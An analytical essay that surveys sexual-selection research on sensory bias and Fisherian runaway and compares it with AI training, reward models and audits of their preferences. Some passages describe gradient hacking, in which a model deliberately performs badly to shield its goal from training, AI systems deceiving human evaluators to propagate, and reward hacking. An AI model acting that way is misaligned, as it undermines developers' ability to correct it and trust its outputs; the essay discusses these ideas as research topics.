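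They studied a family of small seed-eating birds. About a quarter of its 134 species have white dots on their plumage, though the family's common ancestor probably had none. In an earlier experiment, Mizuno and Soma tested 26 star finches, a species with white dots (*Star finches Neochmia ruficauda have a visual preference for white dot patterns*, 2022). They placed two pieces of printed paper in each bird's cage, one with white dots two millimetres across and the other with white stripes of the same width. The birds looked at the dots more often, whether or not they had food. They also pecked at the dots more than at the stripes, but only when hungry, which suggests a connection with searching for seeds.

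The 2023 study repeated the test with 95 birds of 12 species and used an evolutionary tree to account for how closely the species are related. Hungry birds directed about 62% of their looks at the dots, with a 95% interval of 51% to 70%. When the birds had food, the figure fell to 56% and the interval included 50%, so they may have had no preference. Species with and without dotted plumage did not clearly differ, as sensory bias predicts.

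This is suggestive, but it falls some way short of showing that the preference produced the plumage. Mizuno and Soma put the probability that the common ancestor preferred dots when hungry at only 62%. Some species contributed very few birds, including a single painted firetail. All the birds had lived in captivity on a diet of round seeds, so they may have learned to look for dots instead of inheriting the tendency. The study also measured how the birds looked at pieces of paper, not how they chose mates.

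Nancy Burley's experiments came closer to mate choice. Burley and Symanski (1998, *A Taste for the Beautiful*) fitted artificial crests to two species of Australian finch whose lineage has no crested species. Both species preferred partners with white crests, and the preference had not weakened after 12 weeks. They did not prefer the other colours tested, which is evidence against a simple taste for novelty.

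Novelty is harder to rule out as an explanation in sailfin mollies. MacLaren (2024), in *Aesthetic preference for artificially selected color variant affects mate choice copying behavior*, offered wild-type females two dummy males of the same size, moved back and forth by a motor so that their behaviour could not differ. Females preferred a dummy with the gold colour of an aquarium strain to one with normal colouring, even after seeing another female beside the normal one. In the same study, females abandoned a larger male after seeing another female beside a smaller one. MacLaren concludes that they may like gold, novelty in general, or both.

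Burley's best-known finding entered textbooks, but later work has cast doubt on it. In the 1980s she reported that male zebra finches wearing red leg bands were more attractive than males wearing green ones, and had about twice as many offspring with their partners. Wang, Forstmeier and colleagues (2018), in *Irreproducible text-book "knowledge"*, found 39 publications on red and green bands, of which 23 supported the effect, 8 gave partial support and 8 found no effect. They then analysed eight experiments of their own with 730 banded birds from four captive populations, and used DNA to assign 1,440 offspring to their parents. Band colour explained none of the variation in how many offspring a bird had. In the published studies, the estimated effect shrank towards zero as sample size increased, a typical sign that researchers had selectively reported positive results.

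Law's *Replication Failures Highlight Biases in Ecology and Evolution Science* reports that the evolutionary biologist Leigh Simmons still considers Burley's studies valid and suggests that diet or the type of plastic might explain the difference. That is possible, but Wang and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied between their populations or experiments. The failure to replicate Burley's results makes independent replication more important, since many studies of hidden preferences used small samples. It doesn't refute the crest experiments, which tested a different ornament.

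### How recognition produces a bias

Psychologists have found a more general source of sensory bias in how animals learn to tell things apart, so the explanation doesn't need a separate story about worms or seeds for every case. In a 1959 experiment, Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a disc lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometres, and gave some of them no reward at a slightly longer wavelength. When Hanson later tested these birds on a range of colours, they pecked most at around 540 nanometres. This shift in preference past the rewarded colour, away from the unrewarded one, is called *peak shift*.

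An example with invented numbers shows one way the bias could arise. A hen learns to approach males with 10-centimetre tails and to avoid those of another species, whose tails measure 6 centimetres. Her attraction and aversion extend to similar lengths, each following a bell curve centred on the length she learned. The curves have equal heights and standard deviations of 3 centimetres. Her response to a tail is the attraction minus the aversion. At 10 centimetres she still feels some aversion, which at first falls faster than her attraction as tails get longer. She therefore responds most strongly to a tail of about 11.2 centimetres, which she has never seen. The bias has a limit, since she responds less to a 13-centimetre tail than to a 10-centimetre one.

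If hens always learn from the same two examples, tails should lengthen to 11.2 centimetres and stop, which is exploitation. If each generation of hens instead learns from the males of its own time, and those males have already reached the length the previous generation preferred, the favourite length moves to about 12.1 centimetres and then to 12.6. The steps shrink because the other species' tails are left further behind. If those tails also lengthened and stayed 4 centimetres shorter, each step would be 1.2 centimetres. In both versions where hens learn from the males of their own time, trait and preference push each other, but without the acceleration that Fisher described.

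Lindsay and colleagues distinguish peak shift from two related patterns. In an *area shift*, the most preferred stimulus stays the same, but the animal responds more to stimuli on one side of it than on the other. In an *open-ended* preference, the response doesn't decline anywhere in the range tested. Because the three patterns would affect an ornament differently, the researchers recommend testing animals at many points along a scale instead of offering a choice between only two, as most of the experiments described above did.

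Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak argued in 1993 that such biases are a by-product of recognition. They simulated small neural networks, each with a grid of input cells for a retina, and showed them crude bird-like figures. Random mutation altered the networks' connections, and in each generation Enquist and Arak kept the networks that best told long-tailed figures from short-tailed ones. When they tested the networks on new figures, some responded more strongly to tails longer than any they had been shown before. When the figures could evolve as well, they became more exaggerated.

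Selection rewarded the networks only for responding correctly to the familiar figures, not for scoring extreme tails highly, and it left their responses to other figures unconstrained. A network that distinguishes long tails from short ones by adding up evidence of length will tend to give an even longer tail a higher score.

Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that biologists were reading too much into very simple networks. A real animal must recognise a mate at different distances and angles and against changing backgrounds, which the networks of a few dozen simulated cells did not do. The networks' bias towards very long tails also depended on the examples they were shown. Selection would have removed it if some of those tails had belonged to the wrong species. The simulations therefore show that recognition can produce a preference for exaggeration, but not how often it does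 so in nature.

Later work has given the general idea some support. Renoult, Bovet and Raymond (2016), in *Beauty is in the efficient coding of the beholder*, trained a model of the early visual cortex on ten images of natural scenes, so that it could represent each scene with few of its units active at once. They then measured how sparsely it represented photographs of 234 women's faces that it had not been trained on. Men tended to rate faces as more attractive when the model represented them more sparsely. Sparseness accounted for between 4% and 17% of the variation in attractiveness, depending on the photographs and the measure. The result is a correlation, so something else about the faces could explain it. AI judges are also trained recognisers, so they too could have preferences that nobody taught them.

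### Measuring the covariance

Two studies in the early 1990s seemed to find the covariance between trait and preference that the genetic form of Fisher's process requires. One was Theo Bakker's 1993 study of three-spined sticklebacks, whose males turn red in the breeding season. He reported that redder fathers had redder sons, and that the sisters of redder sons preferred red males more strongly.

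Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo bred stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks. For 13 generations they selected males with either unusually long or unusually short stalks for their body size. They did not select females for their preferences, but females from the short-stalked lines came to prefer short-stalked males, while females from the long-stalked and unselected lines preferred long stalks. Selecting for the male ornament had also changed the female preference, as the Fisher process requires.

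Broader surveys disagree about how typical these cases are. Greenfield, Alem and colleagues (2014), in *The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection*, combined the published measurements and found a significant positive correlation in fewer than 20% of species, with a weighted average across species that was only slightly positive. No thorough study that covered several subgroups of a species had found a significant positive correlation. Fowler-Finn and Rodriguez (2016), in *The causes of variation in the presence of genetic covariance*, reported that 63% of 43 studies had detected covariance, and called it widespread.

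The two surveys' results are closer than they look. One counted species with a significant positive result and the other counted studies that detected covariance, so a species studied several times could carry more weight in the second. Covariance can also be common but weak. Fowler-Finn and Rodriguez found that genetic variation in the preference itself best predicted a positive result. Eight of the nine studies in which preference was highly heritable detected covariance. This fits the theory, in which covariance depends on that variation.

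The usual methods may also hide the covariance. Hosken and Wilson point out in *The problem of measuring trait-preference correlations without disrupting them* that experimenters normally decide which animals mate so that they can compare relatives, which removes the free choice that creates the covariance. If the genes for ornament and preference are on different chromosomes, one generation of assigned mating halves the association. A true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1, and after two generations as 0.05. Most studies have also used samples about a tenth of the size needed to detect a plausible correlation. Hosken and Wilson suggest letting the animals choose and working out the family relationships afterwards.

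*Genotype-by-Environment Interactions for Female Mate Choice of Male Cuticular Hydrocarbons* examined the waxy scents on the bodies of fruit flies. The correlations between female preference and male attractiveness were consistently positive, but none was significant. Small samples could explain results like these. Alternatively, females may judge males on so many features that no single one is strongly associated with their preference.

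Roff (2025), in *The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix*, tracked male traits and female preference for 11 generations in sand crickets, whose males attract females by calling. Each female could move between two males in separate containers. In two of the four lines, Roff mated each female with the male she preferred, which from the third generation meant the one she visited most. In the other two lines, he mated females at random.

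In every generation from the third on, the preferred males called for longer than the rejected ones, by enough to put calling time under strong selection. Given the standard formula and Roff's estimate of heritability, direct selection alone should have raised average calling time by about a quarter of a standard deviation over eight generations, but it did not rise. Roff attributes this to genes that affect several parts of the song, so that selection on the other parts cancelled the effect on calling time. The models in the previous section cannot represent this because they include only one ornament and one preference.

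By the 11th generation, female crickets in randomly mated lines had weaker preferences for long calling, loud calls and fast chirping than those in lines that mated by choice. This suggests that choice helped maintain these preferences, but not that it strengthened them beyond their original level.

Of the 14 features of song that Roff measured, only two showed a significant genetic correlation with female preference. Random mating should have removed nearly all of any correlation created by mate choice, unless the genes lay close together on a chromosome. Yet the correlations were no weaker in the randomly mated lines, although the estimates were very imprecise. Roff suspects that some genes affect both song and preference, in which case mate choice would be only partly responsible for the correlations.

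The crickets also show that a measured preference can easily mislead. For about 89% of the calling time, only one of the two males was calling, so a female who walked towards whatever she could hear would have appeared to prefer males who called for longer.

### The dispute over the default explanation

In 2010 the ornithologist Richard Prum proposed that when biologists have no evidence about a particular ornament, they should assume it evolved by the process in the Lande and Kirkpatrick models, in which the ornament carries no information about quality. Anyone who thinks that an ornament indicates good genes or direct benefits would have to provide evidence.

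Prum was reacting to decades of research that had assumed ornaments carry information about a male's quality. *Darwin Versus Wallace* supports his proposal for a default hypothesis that makes no claim about quality. A large ornament might accompany good health, because only healthy males can sustain it, or poor health, because growing it is exhausting. Supporters of the handicap principle could count either result, or even no relation, in their favour. Prum's default would require them to say in advance which result would prove them wrong.

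Lindsay and colleagues agree that biologists need a simpler starting point, but think Prum chose the wrong one. A bias in the chooser can start and sustain the exaggeration of an ornament without any change in the preference or any covariance between genes for the ornament and genes for the preference. Bias also applies to threats between rivals, flowers that attract insects and warning colours that deter predators, where mate choice cannot bring together genes for the signal and genes for responding to it. They therefore propose bias as the default for signals in general.

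Researchers who treat bias as the default have the better case on simplicity. Prum's default assumes that both ornament and preference vary heritably, and that choosing reduces the female's fitness little or not at all. It also implies a covariance between ornament and preference that researchers have had trouble finding. But bias is an imperfect default too, because almost any ornament will suit some bias. Unless researchers measure the bias separately, the explanation can be as hard to refute as the handicap principle. Adopting either default only settles who has to produce evidence, and doesn't count as evidence itself.

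### From a bias to a runaway

A sensory bias could in principle start a runaway if females' choices then built up covariance and strengthened the preference. Frame and Servedio (2012) modelled this step in *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias*. They started with females that already preferred conspicuous males, which were also more visible to predators, and introduced a gene that made the preference stronger. In a single population, the gene's frequency rose by no more than 0.0025 in 10,000 generations. One male colour soon became almost universal, which left too little variation for a useful covariance to form. The stronger preference spread only when two populations favoured different males and exchanged a limited number of migrants.

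This result concerns the genetic route. Bailey and Moore proposed that preferences that respond to experience could still escalate without covariance. But the result shows that finding the origin of a preference is not a reason to expect runaway. The evidence that animals can prefer ornaments their species lacks is good, even without the leg bands, because it comes from several research groups and covers fish, frogs and birds. It is less certain that those preferences evolved before the ornaments, because that depends on reconstructing ancestors that nobody can test.

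The evidence for escalation is much weaker. Covariance between trait and preference exists in some species, but it is often too small or too hard to measure to tell whether it exceeds the threshold for a runaway. In 2019 Lindsay and colleagues knew of no case, in the laboratory or the wild, where researchers had shown the genes behind a sexually selected trait evolving rapidly under current or recent sexual selection. The stalk-eyed fly experiment remains among the clearest evidence that changing an ornament can change the preference for it, but people chose which males would breed in that experiment.

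## Arguments over whether AI training resembles mate choice

Miller and Todd (1993) made an early attempt to use mate choice in machines. In *Evolutionary wanderlust*, they added it to a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds candidate solutions by copying, mixing and mutating strings of digits. Each simulated animal had two traits, such as antenna size and wing colour, and genes for a mating preference. An animal might prefer a mate with antennae somewhat bigger and wings somewhat greener than its parent's.

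They gave animals with one combination of traits the best chance of becoming parents, and started the population with preferences pointing directly away from it. For about a dozen generations the population followed its preferences. Natural selection then pulled it back, and by about generation 200 it had reached the best combination and its preferences pointed the same way. But nothing held the preferences there, and by about generation 400 they had drifted in a new direction and the population had followed. When preferences pointed towards the best combination from the start, the population reached it within 50 generations, but later drifted away too.

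Miller and Todd's setup caused some of this wandering. A population of 100 is small enough for chance to matter a lot, and they set a minimum strength for preferences so that preferences could not fade away. They still thought mate choice had practical uses, since preferences for better solutions could speed up a search, and a population that split into species could explore several jet engine designs at once. Miller later wrote about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, in *Biomimetic alignment*, but compared it with the relation between animals' genes and their brains rather than with mate choice.

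### Kidd's question and the missing feedback

In *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?*, Kidd (2022) asked whether the peacock's train resembles *gradient hacking*, a danger in AI training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network in whatever direction most improves its score. In gradient hacking, a network that has acquired its own goal interferes with this process to protect the goal. It might, for example, perform badly whenever training begins to change the goal, so that the change lowers its score.

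Kidd argued that AI training does not resemble mate choice, because no agent directs sexual selection. He did see a resemblance in the results. Peacocks with smaller trains would be more agile, but the hens' preference prevents them from evolving. He added that gradient descent has no population, and that natural selection is probably noisier and more likely to get stuck. He also concluded that a trait can dominate an AI system without serving any purpose.

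Comparing evaluator preferences with gradient hacking answers a narrower question than whether training resembles mate choice. Gradient hacking requires a model that strategically influences its own training, whereas an evaluator's preference for lists can make them more common in a model's answers without anyone planning it.

A commenter on *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?* doubted that Fisher's process made sense even for birds. Suppose a trait value of 0 is best for survival, but hens like 0.5 best. A hen's sons would do best somewhere in between, because they need both to survive and to attract mates. Evolution should move hens' tastes back towards 0, which is negative feedback. Someone replied with two possible sources of positive feedback. First, males who survive despite a large trait may be fitter, so preferring them is beneficial until conditions change. Second, a strong preference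 may carry the trait past the point where it becomes harmful, if the harm takes several generations to affect the choosers. The commenter accepted that tastes could overshoot in some circumstances, but expected selection to correct them afterwards.

The objection fails if, as Lande assumed, selection never acts directly on preferences. If selection does act on them, the objection is still weaker for relative preferences, which move ahead as the males change, than for absolute ones. The same distinction applies to AI judges. A judge who thinks three bullet points are ideal limits how long lists get, while one who wants slightly more structure than in the last batch of answers sets no such limit.

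### Models with a fixed judge

Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, modelled RLHF as a game in which a judge compares answers from two AI models. Each model behaves either as people want or in a misaligned way, and whichever behaviour earns more than average becomes more common. The judge nearly always picks a model that behaves well over one that doesn't, but may favour one model when both behave alike. Mattsson found that an impartial judge trains both models to behave well, and concluded that a judge strongly biased towards one model trains the other to misbehave.

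Suppose, hypothetically, that a judge comparing answers from models A and B mistakenly picks a bad answer over a good one 5% of the time, but favours B in 98% of comparisons between two good answers. If B behaves well, A wins 2% of comparisons by behaving well and 5% by behaving badly, so training pushes A towards bad behaviour.

This result depends on the judge being fairer when both answers are bad. Mattsson's stated condition is that the judge favours the same model in both kinds of tie, but those payoffs lead to a cycle instead. Once A misbehaves, B wins 98% of comparisons if it misbehaves too, compared with 95% if it behaves well. After B switches, A does far better by behaving well again, then so does B, and the cycle restarts.

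The cycle is between the two models, not between a model and the judge, whose bias is a fixed number in the payoffs. This setup can therefore represent exploitation but not runaway. The same is true of the setup in *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), where copies of an AI agent multiply only when they take the action their environment rewards. If the environment rewards one action in 80% of generations and another in the rest, the copies multiply fastest in the long run when 80% of them take the first action. Their behaviour never changes how often the environment rewards each action.

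### Matching the parts

The table matches the parts of mate choice with those of AI training, using the symbols from the worked recursion in the section on mathematical models.

| Mate choice | AI training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser | Judge | Hens belong to the evolving population, while most judges are outside it |
| Ornament | Feature of the policy's outputs that fits a quirk | A policy can show the feature on some prompts and not others |
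| Heritable variation in the ornament (*G*) | Variety among the policy's answers | Developers can increase variety by changing how they sample answers |
| Survival cost (*c*) | Loss of true reward | Predators kill males whatever hens prefer, but a loss of true reward affects training only if something measures it |
| Covariance (*B*) or the effect of exposure (Ψ) | Whatever ties the judge's next version to the policy's outputs | Developers can cut the tie or reverse it |
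| Cost of choosing (κ) | Correction by fresh human labels or checkable answers | Animals cannot avoid the cost, but developers can skip the correction |

The difference over survival costs is the most worrying, because a policy whose lists make its answers worse is penalized only if the judge notices. In the worked recursion, a runaway occurs only if the tie between trait and preference exceeds *c*/*a*, which was 0.4. If the judge misses half of the harm, training responds to only half of *c*, and the threshold falls to 0.2.

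Developers sometimes tie the judge to the policy on purpose. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) reviews methods that update the two together. In some, a language model rewrites the scoring rule after the policy has tried it, based on the policy's failures. Another method, PEBBLE, rescores the policy's stored behaviour whenever the reward model changes, so it does not need to collect new examples. Developers can also tie the two unintentionally, by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's answers or by building the next judge from the policy itself.

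Correcting an evaluator's quirks requires information from outside the training loop. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that systems which generate all their own rewards often fail to develop a reliable judge, and calls human preference data a strict prerequisite. In mathematics, checkable answers could serve the same purpose, but they are little help in judging formatting, such as whether an answer needs a list.

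### Judges and policies have no offspring

A reward model and a policy lack the shared inheritance that Fisher's process relies on. The best reply is that exposure can link preference to trait instead, as Bailey and Moore proposed. They describe a field cricket in which a mutation leaves some males unable to sing. As the mutation becomes more common, females grow up in quieter surroundings, and this changes which males they choose. The males' genes affect the females' preferences through sound alone. Similarly, a policy's answers can affect the preferences of a reward model fitted to comparisons of those answers.

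Some ties between judges and policies are closer to shared inheritance. A developer may build both from the same base model, or use a single model to write answers and judge them. Changing the shared weights could change both what the model writes and which answers it rates highly. Roff similarly suspected that some cricket genes affect both song and preference.

But a tie can also work against runaway. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a method in which developers train the reward model specifically to counter the policy's latest exploits. *J-Zero* (2026) updates its judge every round to keep up with the policy, and the judge's accuracy on a standard test rose from 92.6% to about 94%. The gains were mostly on hard comparisons, which test whether a judge can avoid choosing a polished but flawed answer.

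Showing that a judge learns from a policy is therefore not enough to establish runaway, because the learning might weaken the quirk.

### Gradient descent has a direction and no population

Mutations occur regardless of whether they will help an animal, whereas gradient descent calculates which changes will improve the score. *Genes did misalignment first* makes a similar point, that natural selection involves no estimation or foresight. The paper describes recombination, the shuffling of parents' genes, as an even bigger difference.

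*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) accounts for direction by replacing random mutation with a tree of designs that AI systems choose for their successors. Selection still favours deception as well as ability if deceiving human evaluators helps a system propagate more than its real abilities would allow. The model covers AIs that design other AIs, not ordinary training. But direction doesn't protect ordinary training either, because training moves a policy towards a higher score from the judge, which should make it fit the judge's quirks faster.

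As for the missing population, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, find one among the policy's possible answers. Reinforcement learning makes some answers more probable and others less, just as selection makes some kinds of animal more common. The average level of a trait *T* then changes in one step by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. This is a form of the Price equation, which George Price introduced into evolutionary biology in 1970. The full version has a second term for cases in which the trait score of a given answer changes too.

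For example, suppose half of a policy's answers contain lists, and one training step makes those answers 20% more probable and the others 20% less probable. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of answers with lists rises from 50% to 60%. If no answer contains a list, the covariance is zero and lists cannot spread, just as an ornament cannot evolve without variation.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a user's hint, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the hints in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When only 10% or 25% were right, wrong hints had almost no effect. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so the model came to rely on hints only when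 they were informative. The equation's estimates were within 0.033 of the measured changes in the model's reliance on hints.

This is a good answer to the complaint about populations, but it doesn't show that training resembles evolution in any deeper way. The equation is true of any change in probabilities, whatever caused it, so the close match confirms only that the estimates were accurate. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them. It also doesn't include a chooser whose preference might change.

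Soubki and colleagues' main biological example also fits their argument poorly. They treat the tail feathers of male long-tailed widowbirds, which are about half a metre long, as a trait that accompanies reproductive success without causing it. Yet they cite Malte Andersson's 1982 experiment, in which males with artificially lengthened tails had more mating success, so the females were responding to the tail itself. In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, the reward never depended on following the hint.

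A feature can spread through a policy because the judge rewards it, or because it often appears alongside something else the judge rewards. Only the first case reveals a quirk. Researchers can tell the two apart with an experiment like Andersson's, changing the feature in otherwise identical answers and checking whether the judge's score changes.

### Breeders instead of hens

Selective breeding is the most serious alternative to mate choice as a comparison for AI training, because an AI developer is more like a pigeon breeder than a hen choosing a mate. Both developer and breeder decide what to select for, can change their minds, and are not descended from the population they select from. Developers choose the prompts and the judge, and can stop training when they dislike the results.

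The comparison with breeding also explains side effects. Soubki and colleagues recall that in 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes solely for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Belyaev had no preference for floppy ears, and their spread didn't require his standards to change. An odd habit that a policy picks up during training may be a similar side effect.

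But breeders' standards can change too. A dog breeder might compare puppies with last year's prizewinners instead of a fixed drawing, and prefer those with slightly flatter faces. The breeder's ideal would then change with the dogs, and could keep changing until the dogs had trouble breathing.

The ability to replace a judge is also a limited safeguard, because a new judge does not automatically undo the old one's effects. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins, but creature-filled outputs had already entered the data for a later model.

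Selective breeding is the better default analogy for a single training run with a fixed judge, and for side effects that no judge wanted. Mate choice is more useful when the judge's preferences come partly from the policy's own outputs. Breeders do not usually get their tastes from their animals, so the breeding analogy gives little reason to look for such a link.

### The penalty for straying

Developers usually penalise a policy for straying from its starting model, and a strong enough penalty should keep any feature from growing without limit. Hens apply no such penalty to males that differ from their ancestors.

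How well the penalty works over many rounds depends on which model it refers to. If it always refers to the original model and its pull grows in proportion to the feature, it acts like stronger survival selection against a trait. In the worked recursion, strengthening that selection by 0.1 raises the threshold for runaway from 0.4 to 0.6. A tie of 0.6 between trait and preference, previously strong enough for a runaway, would no longer widen the gap between the forces of choice and survival.

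Suppose developers reset the penalty each round so that it measures distance from the latest policy. The policy then begins every round with no penalty, however far it has already moved from the original. If the judge's preference changes in proportion to the feature, the penalty slows the change in both but leaves the threshold at 0.4. A real KL penalty is more complicated because it depends on the probabilities of whole answers, not on one feature. Even so, developers who reset the penalty shouldn't expect it to limit how far the policy moves in total.

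### Predictions beyond a flawed proxy

People can discuss most judging failures without referring to mate choice. *Against proxy* cites Goodhart's law, the rule from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and reward hacking, its counterpart in machine learning. On this view, overoptimisation happens simply because a judge's score is a flawed proxy for quality. The comparison with mate choice is useful only if it predicts something more specific.

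On the mate-choice analogy, a judge's quirk may be like a sensory bias, a by-product of how the judge came to recognise good answers. If so, judges built from the same base model should share quirks even when their developers fit them to different human comparisons, and policies trained by those judges should pick up similar features. Calling a judge a flawed proxy also leads us to expect errors, but it doesn't help us predict which judges will make the same ones.

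Researchers could test this by building several judges from each of several base models and training them on different sets of comparisons. If the quirks depend mostly on the comparisons and hardly on the base model, the prediction fails. Researchers would also need to avoid counting related judges as independent evidence, just as biologists should with sister species. The prediction could be right even if runaway never happens in AI training, because a sensory bias can shape an ornament even if the bias itself never changes.

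Under the runaway model, by contrast, escalation requires coupling between judge and policy. If developers update a judge on the policy's own outputs, and the coupling is positive and strong enough, the judge's preference should grow stronger each round. Researchers could test this by having each version of the judge re-mark the same old answers. The preference should not grow this way if developers update the judge equally often on an unrelated policy's outputs, so researchers could use that as a control for changes caused by retraining alone.

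On the flawed-proxy view, updating the judge should usually help. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* explains that a policy can start producing outputs that its judge evaluates unreliably, and new comparisons of such outputs should make the judge more accurate. But it also warns that a judge and policy that adapt to each other may settle on a less obvious form of cheating. The two accounts disagree most clearly when updating the judge on the policy's outputs strengthens one of the judge's existing quirks.

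Escalation should also stop when developers cut the coupling, though not necessarily immediately. If they freeze the judge after ten rounds in the worked recursion, its preference stays at 5.8, but the ornament keeps growing from 8 to about 14.5 before the survival penalty balances the judge's preference. An observer who measured only the policy could conclude that freezing the judge had failed. Re-marking old answers would show that the judge's preference had stopped changing.

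Outside correction should also stop escalation if it is strong enough. In the recursion, a correction below a certain threshold turns steady growth into swings that get larger, so an early decline in the quirk would not prove that the correction was sufficient. A flawed proxy, by contrast, might be expected to improve a little with every batch of good human labels. To find out whether there is a threshold, developers would have to measure the judge's taste over several rounds with different amounts of human labelling.

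## Audits of what reward models prefer

Those tests all require measuring a judge's preferences separately from the policy's behaviour. This is fairly easy with a reward model, since anyone with a copy can submit an answer and read the score. Several research groups have done this with freely downloadable reward models. Companies rarely publish the reward models behind their chatbots, so the results apply to those models only by analogy.

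### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a reward model likes bulleted lists. It isn't enough to compare answers that have lists with answers that don't, because the first group may also be longer or better organised. Instead, the auditor takes an answer, rewrites it with a list and as few other changes as possible, and scores both versions. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a preference for a feature *A* as

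R(A) = average of [score with *A* − score without *A*]

over many prompts and pairs of answers. If adding a list raises one answer's score by 1.5 points, raises another's by 0.5 and lowers a third's by 0.5, the strength is 0.5. On the scale used to fit reward models, a difference of half a point means that a rater would pick the answer with the list about 62% of the time.

A pattern in the training data is weaker evidence of what a model relies on than a test of the model itself. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied models that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In a standard training set, the odds of a contradiction are almost three times as high when the word "never" appears, but a model trained on that data may not rely on the word. When the researchers edited out ten such patterns while keeping the meaning, they found that one model depended on nine of them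 and another, trained on the same examples, on only six.

Rewriting can also change more than the auditor intended. Wang and colleagues use rewriting models from three companies, reasoning that these are unlikely to make the same accidental changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests each suspected preference in both directions, adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A general-purpose language model's explanations of why one answer outscored another passed both tests less than 40% of the time. Explanations from models that He and colleagues trained specifically for the task still passed less than 50% of the time. Some of those failures may come from clumsy rewriting, but a plausible explanation of a judge's preferences can't be trusted until someone has tested it.

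Even a perfect audit shows only what would raise the score. Whether a policy learns the feature also depends on how often it already produces it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of training with a KL penalty:

trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward)

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a feature's bonus is big enough to multiply its odds by ten. If 20% of the starting policy's answers have the feature, 71% of the trained policy's answers will. If one in a million has it, one in 100,000 will, and a real training run may never sample it at all. Audits can therefore find strong preferences that never affect any policy.

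### Every possible one-word answer

An auditor who rewrites answers can test only the features somebody has thought of, but an auditor who uses one-word answers can test them exhaustively. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 256,000 tokens for reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

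One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest to "freedom". The Gemma-based model also put "sonder" near the top, a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. It ranked slurs and words for violence lowest, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code.

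Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately in answers that raters reject as harmful, and that reward models therefore learn to give the words themselves low scores. They could not confirm this because developers document their training data poorly.

The comparison between reward models and people used 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick which of two items they rank higher, from a list of about 7,500. Given two random items, a reward model and the site's visitors put them in the same order about 65% of the time, and two reward models did so about 78% of the time. Visitors ranked the universe first, while the reward models placed it 320th on average. Five reward models ranked "unconditional love" first, but one ranked "sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel,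 Escher, Bach*.

The visitors were volunteers who saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so they are an imperfect standard. The disagreement among the reward models is harder to dismiss, because all ten scored the same answers to the same question.

The same study reports that reward models tend to favour common words, which it compares to people's liking for familiar things. But after the researchers adjusted for positive words being more common in English, the effect was significant in eight of ten models when the question was about the worst thing ever and in only two when it was about the best.

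### Tracing a taste to the base model

In the 2025 data, base model on its own explained about a quarter of the variation in how closely the ten rankings agreed. But most of that overlapped with the reward models' performance on a standard test, so the evidence for inheritance was weak. The 2026 study was designed to test inheritance more rigorously.

Christian and colleagues used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into two groups. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and *communion* words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. They scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when it asked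 for the worst.

The difference had a Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages were about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart. If both distributions are bell curves, a random draw from the higher one beats a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. The difference is also relative, since communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten top-scoring tokens even for Llama-based models. Those tokens included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models, and five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models.

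The researchers then looked for the same difference in the underlying language models. Llama gave agency words higher probabilities than Gemma did, both before and after the companies trained them to follow instructions. The researchers also compared the two families by working out what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. By the formula above, that reward is proportional to log(*q*/*p*), apart from a constant, where *p* is a word's probability under Gemma and *q* is its probability under Llama.

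This ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would write in practice. A token that goes from one in a billion to one in a million gets a log ratio of 6.9, while a word that goes from 5% to 50% gets only 2.3. The researchers therefore multiplied the ratio by the average of *p* and *q*, which gives the word a score of 0.63 and the junk token a score of almost zero. With this weighting, "freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

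To measure how much of the difference remains after developers fit a reward model to human choices, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed for the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. Changing the source of the comparisons had little effect, but using more of them helped, and it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the gap.

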